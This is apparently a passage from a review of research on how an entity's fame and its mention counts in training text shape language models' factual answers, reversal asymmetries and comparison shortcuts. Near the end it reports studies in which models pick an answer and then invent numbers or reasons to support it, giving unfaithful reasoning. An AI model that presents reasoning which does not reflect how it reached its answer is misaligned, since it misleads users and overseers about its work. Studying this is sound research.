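For the larger model, *r* is 0.795 and *s* is 0.755. The third correlation could therefore be anywhere from 0.20 to almost 1, so the judgments could correlate more strongly with page views than with mention counts.

The evidence for the claim is stronger among the rarest entities. For these, the judgments correlate with mention counts at about 0.3, while page views correlate with mention counts at only 0.1, so the judgments must reflect something about the training text that page views do not capture. This does not show that mention counts are the main influence on the judgments.

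### Famous names in wrong answers

Mention counts could affect a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one in roughly 40 to 70% of cases, depending on the task.

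If errors did not favour popular entities, the wrong answer would still be more popular than the right one about half the time, so the 40% in that range is not evidence that they do. The medians differ sharply between tasks. For films, the median wrong director had pages in 5 language editions and the median right one in 21, so the errors favoured less popular directors. By the same measure, the wrong performer of a song was slightly more popular than the right one (39 against 31.5), and the wrong birthplace was much more popular (186 against 75).

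GPT-3.5 had the lowest accuracy on birthplaces and repeatedly named the same few cities. Only 13% of its wrong birthplace answers were distinct. The model seems to be guessing from its prior, which may be reasonable because large cities produce more players. When such guesses are wrong, they also tend to be more famous than the correct answer. A model that always answers "Chicago" is wrong only about players born elsewhere, and most other places are less famous than Chicago.

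Popularity was also a poor guide to how confident GPT-3.5 was in its mistakes. For films and songs, its confidence in a wrong answer rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both that answer and the entity in the question. With other measures held constant, this joint count correlated with confidence at 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, while the answer's own popularity had a slightly negative correlation. For example, a film's producer is easy to mistake for its director because the producer's name often appears alongside the film's title. The open models that Ni and colleagues tested on films were more confident in popular wrong answers, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.31.

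Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct test because the researcher controls the wrong answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) keeps each question fixed and replaces the wrong options with more or less popular ones, as measured by page views. Accuracy changed greatly, and differences between questions cannot explain the change.

### Which people and projects models recognise

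Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how widely models recognise particular names. They prompted 36 models for information about each of 4,685 people, tools, companies and other entities, giving the name and a short description such as a job and a field. A model counted as recognising an entity only if its answer included a specific, correct fact that was not in the description and could not be guessed from it. They used another model to grade the answers. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that recognised it. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses contributed almost nothing to the scores.

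Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, compared with 0.40 for ordinary working researchers. Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, and winners of the Nobel Prize and comparable awards scored above 0.95. A tool usually scored higher than the person who made it. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, 0.22. The search company Perplexity scored 0.89, its chief executive Aravind Srinivas 0.75, and its co-founder Johnny Ho, who has three gold medals from the informatics olympiad, 0.28.

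Li and Shi explain these differences by the amount of text attached to each name. A medal alone leads to little text about its winner, and people write about a well-known tool far more often than about its maker. The explanation also fits some apparent exceptions. A course-review website in China with many users scored only 0.14, perhaps because students told each other what it did but not its name. The engineers in the long author list of OpenAI's widely read GPT-5 system card averaged 0.09. The list contains almost no information about any one of them, which suggests that mentions without facts are of little use.

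Citation counts and similar measures of academic success were weak predictors, each explaining about a fifth of the variation in models' recognition of researchers. At the same level of citations, models recognised computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at other universities. For 258 news events, the height of the peak in Wikipedia page views mattered much more than how long readers stayed interested. Li and Shi take this to mean that recognition depends on how much people write about an event at its height. However, they did not count mentions in a training corpus, so they could only infer the amount of text from these patterns.

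They also asked each model which of two entities it recognised better. The answers followed how widely the whole group of models recognised a name, and had almost no relation to that model's own demonstrated knowledge. A model's claim to know a name well may therefore reflect only that the name is famous.

### Other advantages of famous entities

Famous entities differ from obscure ones in more than their mention counts, and a correlation with accuracy cannot separate these differences.

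A model may answer questions about famous entities more accurately even if it has never stored the specific fact. If the answer is well known, a model that guesses from its prior will often be right. If the entity's other attributes are on record, the model may infer the missing one from them.

Questions about obscure entities are also more likely to be faulty. While building *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li found that between a third and almost half of some candidate questions about obscure entities failed a check against the web. About 12% of the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers used an ambiguous name. Li removed or rewrote such questions, but older collections had fewer safeguards. For example, PopQA includes questions of the form "What genre is X?" without specifying which work called X is meant. Faulty questions may therefore account for some of the errors that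 researchers have attributed to rarity.

Finally, a fact about a famous entity usually has more independent sources. A hundred newspaper articles about a musician produce the same mention count as a hundred copies of one press release, but the articles give the facts in different words and alongside different details. Kandpal and colleagues removed all the relevant documents at once, so even their retraining experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of mentions from the effect of their variety.

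## Tests that keep the fact or the name fixed

Matched tests change only one part of a question, so they can rule out differences in difficulty that a plain correlation cannot. One OLMo-2 model accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejected the same fact with the names swapped. The fact is equally difficult in either order, so something else must explain the different answers.

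### The same fact in both directions

He and colleagues looked for such contradictions in four symmetric relations, which hold in both directions if they hold in one: marriage, being siblings, sharing a border and being twin towns. They took true facts from Wikidata5M and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" Because a model may know an entity under another name, they tried up to six names for each entity, or up to 36 versions of each question. They counted a fact as recognised if the model answered "Yes" to any version.

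Each pair had one entity that was mentioned at least 100,000 times in Dolma and one that was rarer. The table shows the percentage of facts that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model recognised, for pairs that the database lists with the famous entity first.

| Mentions of the rarer entity | Spouses, famous first | Spouses, rarer first | Siblings, famous first | Siblings, rarer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
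| Up to 1,000 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 78.6 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8 | 58.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2 | 66.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

For siblings, the gap shrank from 11.1 percentage points to 4.8 and then 0.7 as the rarer sibling became more common. When the database listed the rarer entity first, the model recognised more facts in the reverse order. In the rarest band, it recognised 42.1% of marriages in the database's order and 66.4% with the famous partner first.

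To check that such gaps were not due to chance, He and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the facts a model recognised in one direction but not the other and measures how unevenly they split. If *b* facts succeed only with the famous name first and *c* only with the rarer name first, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the rarest spouses in the table, the published percentages imply that *b* exceeds *c* by about 260, which puts the statistic at 80 or more. The last sibling gap, 0.7 points, was not significant.

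The model also showed no significant gap when both entities had at least 100,000 mentions, recognising 66.6% of these marriages in one direction and 67.3% in the other. But He and colleagues did not order the partners in each pair by mention count. One partner could have 100,000 mentions and the other 100 million, and the database could list either first, so an advantage for the more famous partner would cancel out in the average. The shrinking gaps in the table are better evidence that the effect depends on how unequal the two counts are.

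The flip may not be fully independent evidence either. He and colleagues treat the famous-first and rare-first facts as separate sets because, they say, the database usually records only one direction. But the sets are almost the same size (1,707 and 1,711 for the rarest siblings) and their results are close to mirror images, as we would expect if the database recorded many facts both ways.

### Word order and the reversal curse

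He and colleagues conjecture that the asymmetry comes from word order in the training text. Famous entities tend to be the subjects of sentences, and subjects usually come before objects. Next-token prediction would therefore give a model more practice predicting Raul from Diego than Diego from Raul. They counted how often each entity occurs in Dolma but not how often it occurs as a subject, so the conjecture remains untested.

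The results for borders do not fit the conjecture well. For the rarest places, the OLMo model showed no significant gap, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 recognised significantly more facts with the rarer place first. Those two models did follow the expected pattern for spouses and siblings. Their training data is undisclosed, so the Dolma counts may not describe it well.

The conjecture resembles an earlier finding, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings but always in the same order. After training on sentences that put the description first, the model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from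 a name only 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name from a description than a random one. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they learn from training text.

Berglund et al. controlled the order of the training sentences and used invented people, so fame did not cause the reversal curse they found. He et al. studied facts from ordinary text, which may state a fact in both orders but use one more often. This could explain why their gaps are partial while the reversal curse is almost total. The models in the reversal experiment also had to produce the missing half of the fact, whereas the OLMo models saw both names and only had to judge the claim.

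A second experiment by Berglund and colleagues used real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known actor 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it identified their famous children only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues suspect that few texts put the parent first, though they call the evidence tentative because GPT-4's training data is secret.

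The reversal curse persists even after models train on trillions of tokens. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law. Most facts are rare, and a fact mentioned only a few times may never appear in the reverse order.

Learning a fact in one direction may also do little for the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which can overcome the reversal curse. This worked only if the hidden words sometimes included the entity that came first in the original sentence. Otherwise, accuracy on reversed facts was 0% on all three datasets where they could test this. Even in the models that overcame the curse, the internal states for a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries. If ordinary pretraining also stores the two directions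 separately, each direction needs its own mentions, as the conjecture about subjects and objects would require. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and all the facts were artificial.

Much stronger models still have difficulty with reversed questions, but less of it. Google Research called a question direct if its answer comes second in the Wikipedia text and reverse if its answer comes first. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. When models had only to recognise the answer in a multiple-choice question, rather than produce it, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

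### What a test without false statements leaves open

Every statement in the test by He and colleagues was true, so a model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score. In the rarest band of twin towns, with the famous town named first, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered "Yes" to 88.8% of the statements and the OLMo model (32 billion) to 17.6%. The smaller model is unlikely to have learned five times as many obscure twinnings, and probably just answers "Yes" more readily.

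Trying many names makes a wrong "Yes" more likely. If a model wrongly answered "Yes" to 5% of false questions, and its answers to the 36 versions of each question were independent, it would accept at least one version of 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%, of false claims. The true figure would be lower, because answers about the same two entities are far from independent and many entities have fewer than six names. Calculating it would require testing the model on false statements.

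A general readiness to agree would raise the scores in both directions, so it could not produce the gap by itself. A simple preference for famous names could not produce it either, because both versions contain the same two names. A readiness to accept claims that begin with a famous name, whether or not they are true, could produce it. A control could test for this by asking whether Diego Maradona has a sibling with the name of an unrelated, obscure person, and then swapping the two names. If the model also accepted more of these false claims with Maradona first, part of the original gap would reflect bias rather than knowledge.

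This possibility is worth taking seriously. Google Research found that models did no worse on reverse questions when the questions were multiple-choice, where a tendency to say "Yes" cannot help, although it did not arrange the names by fame. Fame can also lead a model to choose a false answer. In an example from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

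### One entity under different names

A test can also keep the fact and its direction fixed and change only the name. Nishida and colleagues did this with Wikipedia redirects, the pages that send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They collected almost 16,000 pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use the article's title or another name. Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when the question used Guetta's pseudonym Jack Back.

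In a preliminary test on PopQA questions, Pythia-12B answered 7,106 questions correctly under the standard name but got about 40% of them wrong under the other name. It answered another 608 correctly only under the other name. In the main study, which covered 13 models, small changes such as a missing accent or full stop did the least harm, and initials were especially difficult.

Nishida and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depends more on how often the training data mentions an entity under any name or on how often it uses the name in the question. The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly each count tracks accuracy after controlling for the other. For Pythia-12B on questions that used standard names, the partial correlation was 0.148 for the entity count and −0.009 for the name count. Mentions under other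 names therefore seem to help a model answer questions that use the standard name.

With alternative names, both counts predicted accuracy. The entity count was still the better predictor for Pythia-12B (0.146 against 0.064), but the name count was better for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (0.114 against 0.065). All these relationships are weak, and even the strongest simple correlation, 0.244, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. This part of the study also compares different facts, so it lacks the main advantage of the matched pairs.

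*ShadowBench* (2026) removes the name and tests whether models can still answer questions about the entity. The strongest models did better on popular entities in every category, while 8-billion-parameter models showed this pattern less consistently. Models that reasoned before answering also did better, because they could work out the hidden name and then answer as if the question had contained it.

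### The same reasoning about famous and obscure entities

*CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) rewrites existing questions and claims that require both factual knowledge and common sense so that they use obscure entities. One original question was whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president. To answer it, a model needs their dates in office and the common sense to compare them. The rewritten question is whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members.

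Accuracy fell by 15 to 27 percentage points on questions and by 20 to 42 on claims. Without worked examples, OpenAI's o1 dropped from 88% to 67% on questions but still answered yes or no 97% of the time. It mostly guessed or reasoned from false facts when it could have declined to answer. Part of the drop comes from harder questions, because the rewriting sometimes changed more than the entity. Some original claims, such as "All nuns act in holy ways", named no entity. In other cases, Toroghi and colleagues deliberately added a step, for example by replacing a city with a person born in an obscure city, so the model also had to know the birthplace.

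A later dataset controls the reasoning more closely by using the same rules for entities that are mentioned more often and less often. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) started with general rules, such as when a person needs no visa to attend an event abroad, and filled them with real entities from Wikidata to make 15,000 "why" questions. They divided the questions into two equal halves by how many Wikidata entries mention the entities. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched at least one accepted explanation.

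The gaps were much smaller than in the earlier study. OpenAI's o3 answered 68.5% of questions correctly in the more famous half and 67.9% in the less famous half, a difference well within sampling error for 7,500 questions each. GPT-5.1 scored 60.5% and 57.1%, and Llama 3.3, which had the largest gap of the five language models, scored 43.4% and 39.2%. Models can apparently apply a rule to an obscure person almost as well as to a famous one.

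The design probably understates the effect of fame, though. Splitting the questions into halves puts many moderately known entities in both, and Wikidata counts are a poor proxy for mentions in training text. The questions also contain clues to their answers. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah for president of South Korea, and an accepted answer is that the public did not elect Choi. A model can give that answer without knowing anything about An Chang-ok. Even in answers that GPT-4o judged correct, more of the supporting details were false when the entities were less famous.

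### One name with two meanings

"Nike" is a company and a Greek goddess, and "Amazon" is a company, a region and a mythical warrior. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else. They first checked that every model could describe both meanings. Then they asked for a property that fits the intended meaning, such as a founding year for the company or a gender for the mythical figure. They graded whether the model chose the intended meaning, not whether its facts were right.

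Each model sorted the names into groups without further guidance, which showed which meaning it preferred. When the question was about the preferred meaning, models chose correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the other meaning. Stating the type of entity in the question raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%.

Only two of the six models took Nike to be the goddess when asked for its gender, and only one took Amazon to be the mythical figure. Mixtral replied that Amazon is a company and has no gender. When the question stated the type of entity, all six interpreted both names correctly. The companies' Wikipedia pages had about four and eight times as many views as those of their mythical namesakes. By contrast, the god Mars has far more page views than the food company, and only two models took Mars to be the company when asked for its founding year.

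A question about gender should be strong evidence that a name doesn't refer to a company, so these errors show that models can answer with a popular meaning even when the wording clearly points to another. Other errors have a simpler explanation. When asked for the speed of "Jaguar", none of the models gave the animal's speed, although the animal has more page views than the car maker. Cars have speeds too, so the wording didn't clearly point to the animal. The test covered 49 names but only six models, so the result for any single name depends on six answers.

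The models had the most trouble with "Boeing". None treated it as a person when asked for a date of birth, and only two did when the question called Boeing a person. The company's page had about 16 times as many views as that of its founder, William Boeing.

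## Tests that set fame against the model's own knowledge

A model that says France is larger than Brazil may have stored the wrong areas, or it may have stored the right ones but not used them. To tell which, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models to compare two entities and, separately, to give the number for each. The models often chose the wrong entity even when the numbers they gave were accurate enough to identify the right one.

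### Asking for the comparison and for the numbers

The test covers ten attributes taken from Wikidata: country population, city population, river length, mountain elevation, building height, stadium capacity, university enrolment, people's social media follower counts, the atomic numbers of elements and the heat of chilli peppers. Most categories contain about 1,000 entities, but there are only 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers. Where Wikidata had more candidates, Lehmann and colleagues took the most popular ones according to QRank, which ranks entities by page views. They then split each category into a lower and a higher half by value and paired every entity with one random partner from each half, so that some comparisons were close and others were easy.

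Each pair appeared in twelve prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller, and each wording named the two entities in both orders. The models had to reply with a name only. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for each entity's number in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. They used three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model gets right.
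- Internal consistency is the share of comparisons that agree with the model's own numbers, whether or not those numbers are correct.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model would get right by following its own numbers.

Numerical accuracy depends only on whether the model's numbers are in the right order. If a model puts the Danube at 2,000 km and the Nile at 5,000 km, both lengths are wrong, but the numbers are still in the right order because the Nile is longer.

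The ten models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Their numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than their pairwise accuracy, so they would have done better by recalling their own two numbers and comparing them. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but lower pairwise accuracy, so better stored numbers cannot fully explain why larger models compare more accurately.

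One scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap between the two kinds of accuracy. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the true value, because models sometimes mentioned a year as well. This made the scoring somewhat more lenient for numerical answers than for comparisons.

### Separating fame from knowledge

Many people have heard of Mount Everest because it is the highest mountain, so a model that picks Everest could be relying on its height or on its fame. To separate the two, Lehmann and colleagues described every comparison by four yes-or-no features:

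- whether the larger entity is the more popular one, according to QRank;
- whether the larger entity comes first in the prompt;
- whether the larger entity's name is more closely associated with words such as "longest" than with words such as "shortest";
- whether the model's own numbers put the two entities in the right order.

The researchers estimated the third feature, co-occurrence, from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. This feature can be misleading. For example, the embeddings associate the Mystic River (113 km) with length more strongly than they do the Bega River (256 km).

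Four yes-or-no features have 16 possible combinations. For each prompt wording, the researchers counted the comparisons in the rarest combination and kept that many from each of the other 15. In this balanced subset, the more famous entity is the larger one exactly half the time, whatever the other three features are. If a model still does better when the more famous entity is larger, this cannot be because its numbers were also right more often in those comparisons.

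Balancing discards a lot of data. For Qwen3-32B, it left 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons and only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons. The country sample is therefore small, and it is also slightly unbalanced, because the size of a fully balanced subset must be a multiple of 16.

The effect of each feature is expressed as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the feature favours the right answer / accuracy when it does not

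If a model is right 72% of the time when the larger entity is more famous and 60% of the time when the smaller one is, its risk ratio for popularity is 72/60, or 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that popularity makes no difference.

Order was a stronger surface cue than popularity or co-occurrence in every model. Popularity had risk ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and co-occurrence had ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to choose. In most small and mid-sized models, order also mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. In the largest models, the risk ratio for having the right numbers reached about 1.5.

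Risk ratios are a poor way to compare models because they depend on the starting accuracy. A gain of 10 points gives a ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50%, but 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. Lehmann and colleagues warn against such comparisons, but they also cite the rising ratios as a sign that larger models rely more on their own numbers. Their analysis of individual answers is better evidence for that conclusion.

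The popularity effect could also have another cause. The balanced subset controls for whether a model's numbers are in the right order but not for how far apart the true values are. If entities like Everest are famous because they are extreme, comparisons in which the famous entity is larger will also tend to have wider gaps, which makes them easier. A standard formula gives the strength a hidden factor would need to explain away a risk ratio *RR* completely:

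*RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

To explain a popularity ratio of 1.1, the hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.43 with both popularity and correct answers, which is a fairly weak association. For the order effect, the minimum reaches 3.28 in Qwen3-1.7B. Wide gaps are also unlikely to explain the order effect, because every pair appeared in both orders.

QRank is also only a proxy for mention counts. Among the 200 most mentioned entities of each type, Mozafari and colleagues found that the rank correlation between page views and mention counts was 0.70 for locations but only 0.28 for organisations. QRank therefore probably tracks mention counts more closely for rivers and mountains than for universities.

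### Four possible outcomes for two rivers

To find out what individual answers were based on, Lehmann and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which entity a language model would choose. The regression used only order, popularity and co-occurrence, and its average accuracy was between 59% and 70%, depending on the language model. For the smallest language models, these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

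The Breg and the Krka, two European rivers, illustrate the method. When asked for their lengths, Qwen3-32B gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka. The true lengths are 49 km and 73 km. If the question is which river is shorter, the answer based on the model's figures is the Krka, but the correct answer is the Breg. The table lists the four possible outcomes.

| River the surface cues predict | River the model chooses | What explains the choice |
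|---|---|---|
| Breg | Krka | The model's numbers |
| Krka | Krka | The numbers, the cues or both |
| Breg | Breg | The cues |
| Krka | Breg | Neither |

For this pair, the numbers give the wrong answer because the model overestimated the length of the Breg. Across the dataset, when the numbers and the cues disagreed, answers that followed the numbers were usually right and those that followed the cues were usually wrong. When the two agreed and the model followed them, its answer was almost always right. Few answers followed neither the numbers nor the cues, especially in the larger models.

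When the cues conflicted with their own numbers, the 1-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models more often followed the cues, while the larger models more often followed their numbers. But Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B still frequently went against their numbers, which explains why their good numbers did not lead to good comparisons.

When the numbers and the cues agree, the model's choice alone cannot show which it used. Lehmann and colleagues therefore repeated these questions with only the order of the two names reversed. In almost every model, about 30% of the answers stayed the same even though the cues now predicted the other entity, so the numbers probably determined those answers. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often switched to the other entity, as the change of order predicted. In the larger models, about half the answers remained ambiguous because neither the model's choice nor the cues' prediction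 changed.

### When models use their numbers

Large models mostly followed their numbers when the two numbers were far apart and changed little across different wordings of the question. To show this, Lehmann and colleagues took the comparisons in which the numbers and the cues disagreed, and split them by whether the model followed its numbers or the cues. They measured the difference between the two groups with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups.

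For the gap between a model's two numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale, *d* rose from about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models to 0.79 at 32 billion. If both groups of answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.79 means that a random answer that followed the numbers has a wider gap than a random answer from the other group about 71% of the time. With a *d* of 0.04, this happens 51% of the time, so the gap is almost useless for predicting what a very small model will do.

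To measure stability, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's three answers about an entity by their average. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 give a value of about 0.4, and three identical answers give 0. Models tended to follow the cues when this value was high and when their answers were far from the truth. This pattern was also clearest in the largest models.

Relying on numbers makes sense when they are far apart, because even rough numbers will then be in the right order. An error of 50 km could reverse the order of two rivers that a model estimates to be 120 and 76 km long, but not of two that it estimates to be 6,000 and 100 km long.

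Lehmann and colleagues conclude that models switch between two strategies, and that larger models are better at choosing which one to use. But a model that always combined its numbers with the cues, as Bayes' rule combines evidence with a prior, would produce a similar pattern without switching, because the gap between its numbers would outweigh the cues only when it was wide. The effect sizes describe when answers followed the numbers, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

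### Whether falling back on fame is rational

Lehmann and colleagues point out that when a model's numbers are unreliable, relying on another cue may be rational. This is true only if the cue matches the base rate, which here is how often the more famous entity is the larger one. Their data include that rate for each category.

| Category | Pairs in which the more popular entity is larger |
|---|---|
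| Countries | 68% |
| Stadiums | 65% |
| Cities | 63% |
| Rivers, universities, peppers | 61% |
| People | 58% |
| Mountains | 56% |
| Buildings | 50% |
| Chemical elements | 24% |

Fame is a fairly useful guide for countries but useless for buildings. For elements it is misleading, because the best-known ones, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, have low atomic numbers. The better guess is that the less famous element has the higher number.

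Even for countries, fame is weak evidence. The more famous country is the right answer 68% of the time, which gives odds of about 2.1 to 1 in its favour. If a model's numbers point to the less famous country, and such numbers are right 80% of the time, they give odds of 4 to 1 the other way. Assuming fame and the numbers are independent evidence, the less famous country is still the better answer, by about 1.9 to 1. Fame should decide the answer only if the numbers are right less than 68% of the time for countries, or less than 61% for rivers.

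The models relied on surface cues more often than this reasoning can justify. A model that weighed its numbers and the cues correctly would be at least as accurate as one that always followed its numbers, but these models were consistently less accurate. Their clearest mistake was relying on the order of the entities, which was the strongest cue even though each pair appeared in both orders, so an entity's position carried no information about its size.

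People use a similar shortcut, called the recognition heuristic. Someone who recognises only one of two cities infers that it has the larger population. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment by Goldstein and Gigerenzer in which a median of 93% of judgments fitted this rule. According to the review, the rule sometimes gives better results than using the knowledge a person has. But it applies only when one of the names is unfamiliar. The models were comparing mostly well-known entities and could give a number for both, so the success of the human shortcut does not strongly justify the models' shortcut.

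### What written-out reasoning changes

Lehmann and colleagues also let three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. In the two larger models, the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence became negligible. In the smallest, the effect of order shrank but was still large, and the effects of popularity and co-occurrence stayed about the same.

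Even with reasoning, the answers did not always agree with the models' numbers. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that a model often seemed to have chosen an answer before recalling any numbers, and then produced numbers that supported that answer. Sometimes the model skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens.

The consistency measure compares each answer with the numbers the model gave without reasoning, so some of the remaining inconsistency comes from better recall during reasoning. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave lengths of 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka. When it reasoned, it made better estimates of perhaps 30 km for the Breg and around 70 km for the Krka. It also mentioned that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that a longer river could have more of them. It then correctly chose the Breg as the shorter river, which counts as inconsistent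 because it contradicts the direct estimates. Similarly, Qwen3-8B rated a chilli called Dragon's Breath at 1 million Scoville units when asked directly and at about 2.5 million when it reasoned, close to the true 2.48 million.

Stronger models also produce reasoning that supports contradictory answers, although most do so rarely. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where the right answer to one is yes and to the other no. They asked each question ten times. They counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of such pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended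 reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and correctly explained that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" more often than "yes", arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. In other cases, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates.

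Across the eight models with enough contradictory pairs to analyse, a median of 18% of those pairs cited the same facts both times and changed only the argument. These contradictions cannot have arisen because different wordings led the model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. But the bias was towards "yes" or "no", and they had removed obscure entities, so their results do not show how often models invent reasons for choosing a famous name.

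More reasoning did not always reduce contradictions. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the share of contradictory pairs rose slightly. At the lower limit, the model failed at least once to give a clear yes or no on 27% of the questions, often citing a lack of information. This fell to 6.5% at the higher limit, where the model sometimes gave made-up reasons for an answer.

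### Whether the results hold for stronger models

Lehmann and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the strongest models of 2026. Chan and colleagues confirmed that size matters within the OLMo-2 series, where the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare countries by area and those with 1 and 7 billion never did.

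*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* covers more capable models and uses multiple-choice questions that require several facts. Replacing randomly chosen wrong options with ones more famous than the right one lowered the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 65.1% to 58.7% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. The same change barely affected Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B by 4 points. A possible reason is that some very famous names have little to do with the question and are easy to rule out.

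The study also includes a test similar to the one with numbers. Five open models first answered the questions without any options. For each question they got right, they were then given four options, with every wrong one more famous than the right one. They chose correctly only 52% of the time, again contradicting answers they could give when asked directly. This figure alone does not show how much of the failure was due to fame, since less famous wrong options might also have misled them.

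Newer models may also be better at combining stored facts without writing out their reasoning, as a direct comparison requires. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of these two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, though its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

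## Training experiments that change how often entities appear

Famous entities differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how often they are mentioned, so even a careful test on a trained model cannot show that mention frequency caused its answers. To establish a cause, researchers have to change one property of the training text, keep everything else the same, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. If they do, that property is a cause, though not necessarily the only one.

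Retraining is expensive, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate such effects without it. They suspected that a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" only because Chicago is the place that appears most often alongside Obama in the training text. They drew a diagram of everything they believed could affect the answer and adjusted for the other influences with a standard formula:

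P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*)

*X* is whether a candidate answer is the one that appears most often with the entity, and *Y* is whether the model chooses it. The formula sums over the values of *z*, which stands for the other influences. do(*X*) means that someone sets *X* deliberately instead of just observing it.

Appearing most often with the entity raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 18.5 percentage points in BERT-base, an early model that fills in missing words, but by only 5.8 points in a version of RoBERTa, a similar model. These estimates are right only if the diagram includes every factor that affects both the text and the answer. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable, so retraining remains the better test.

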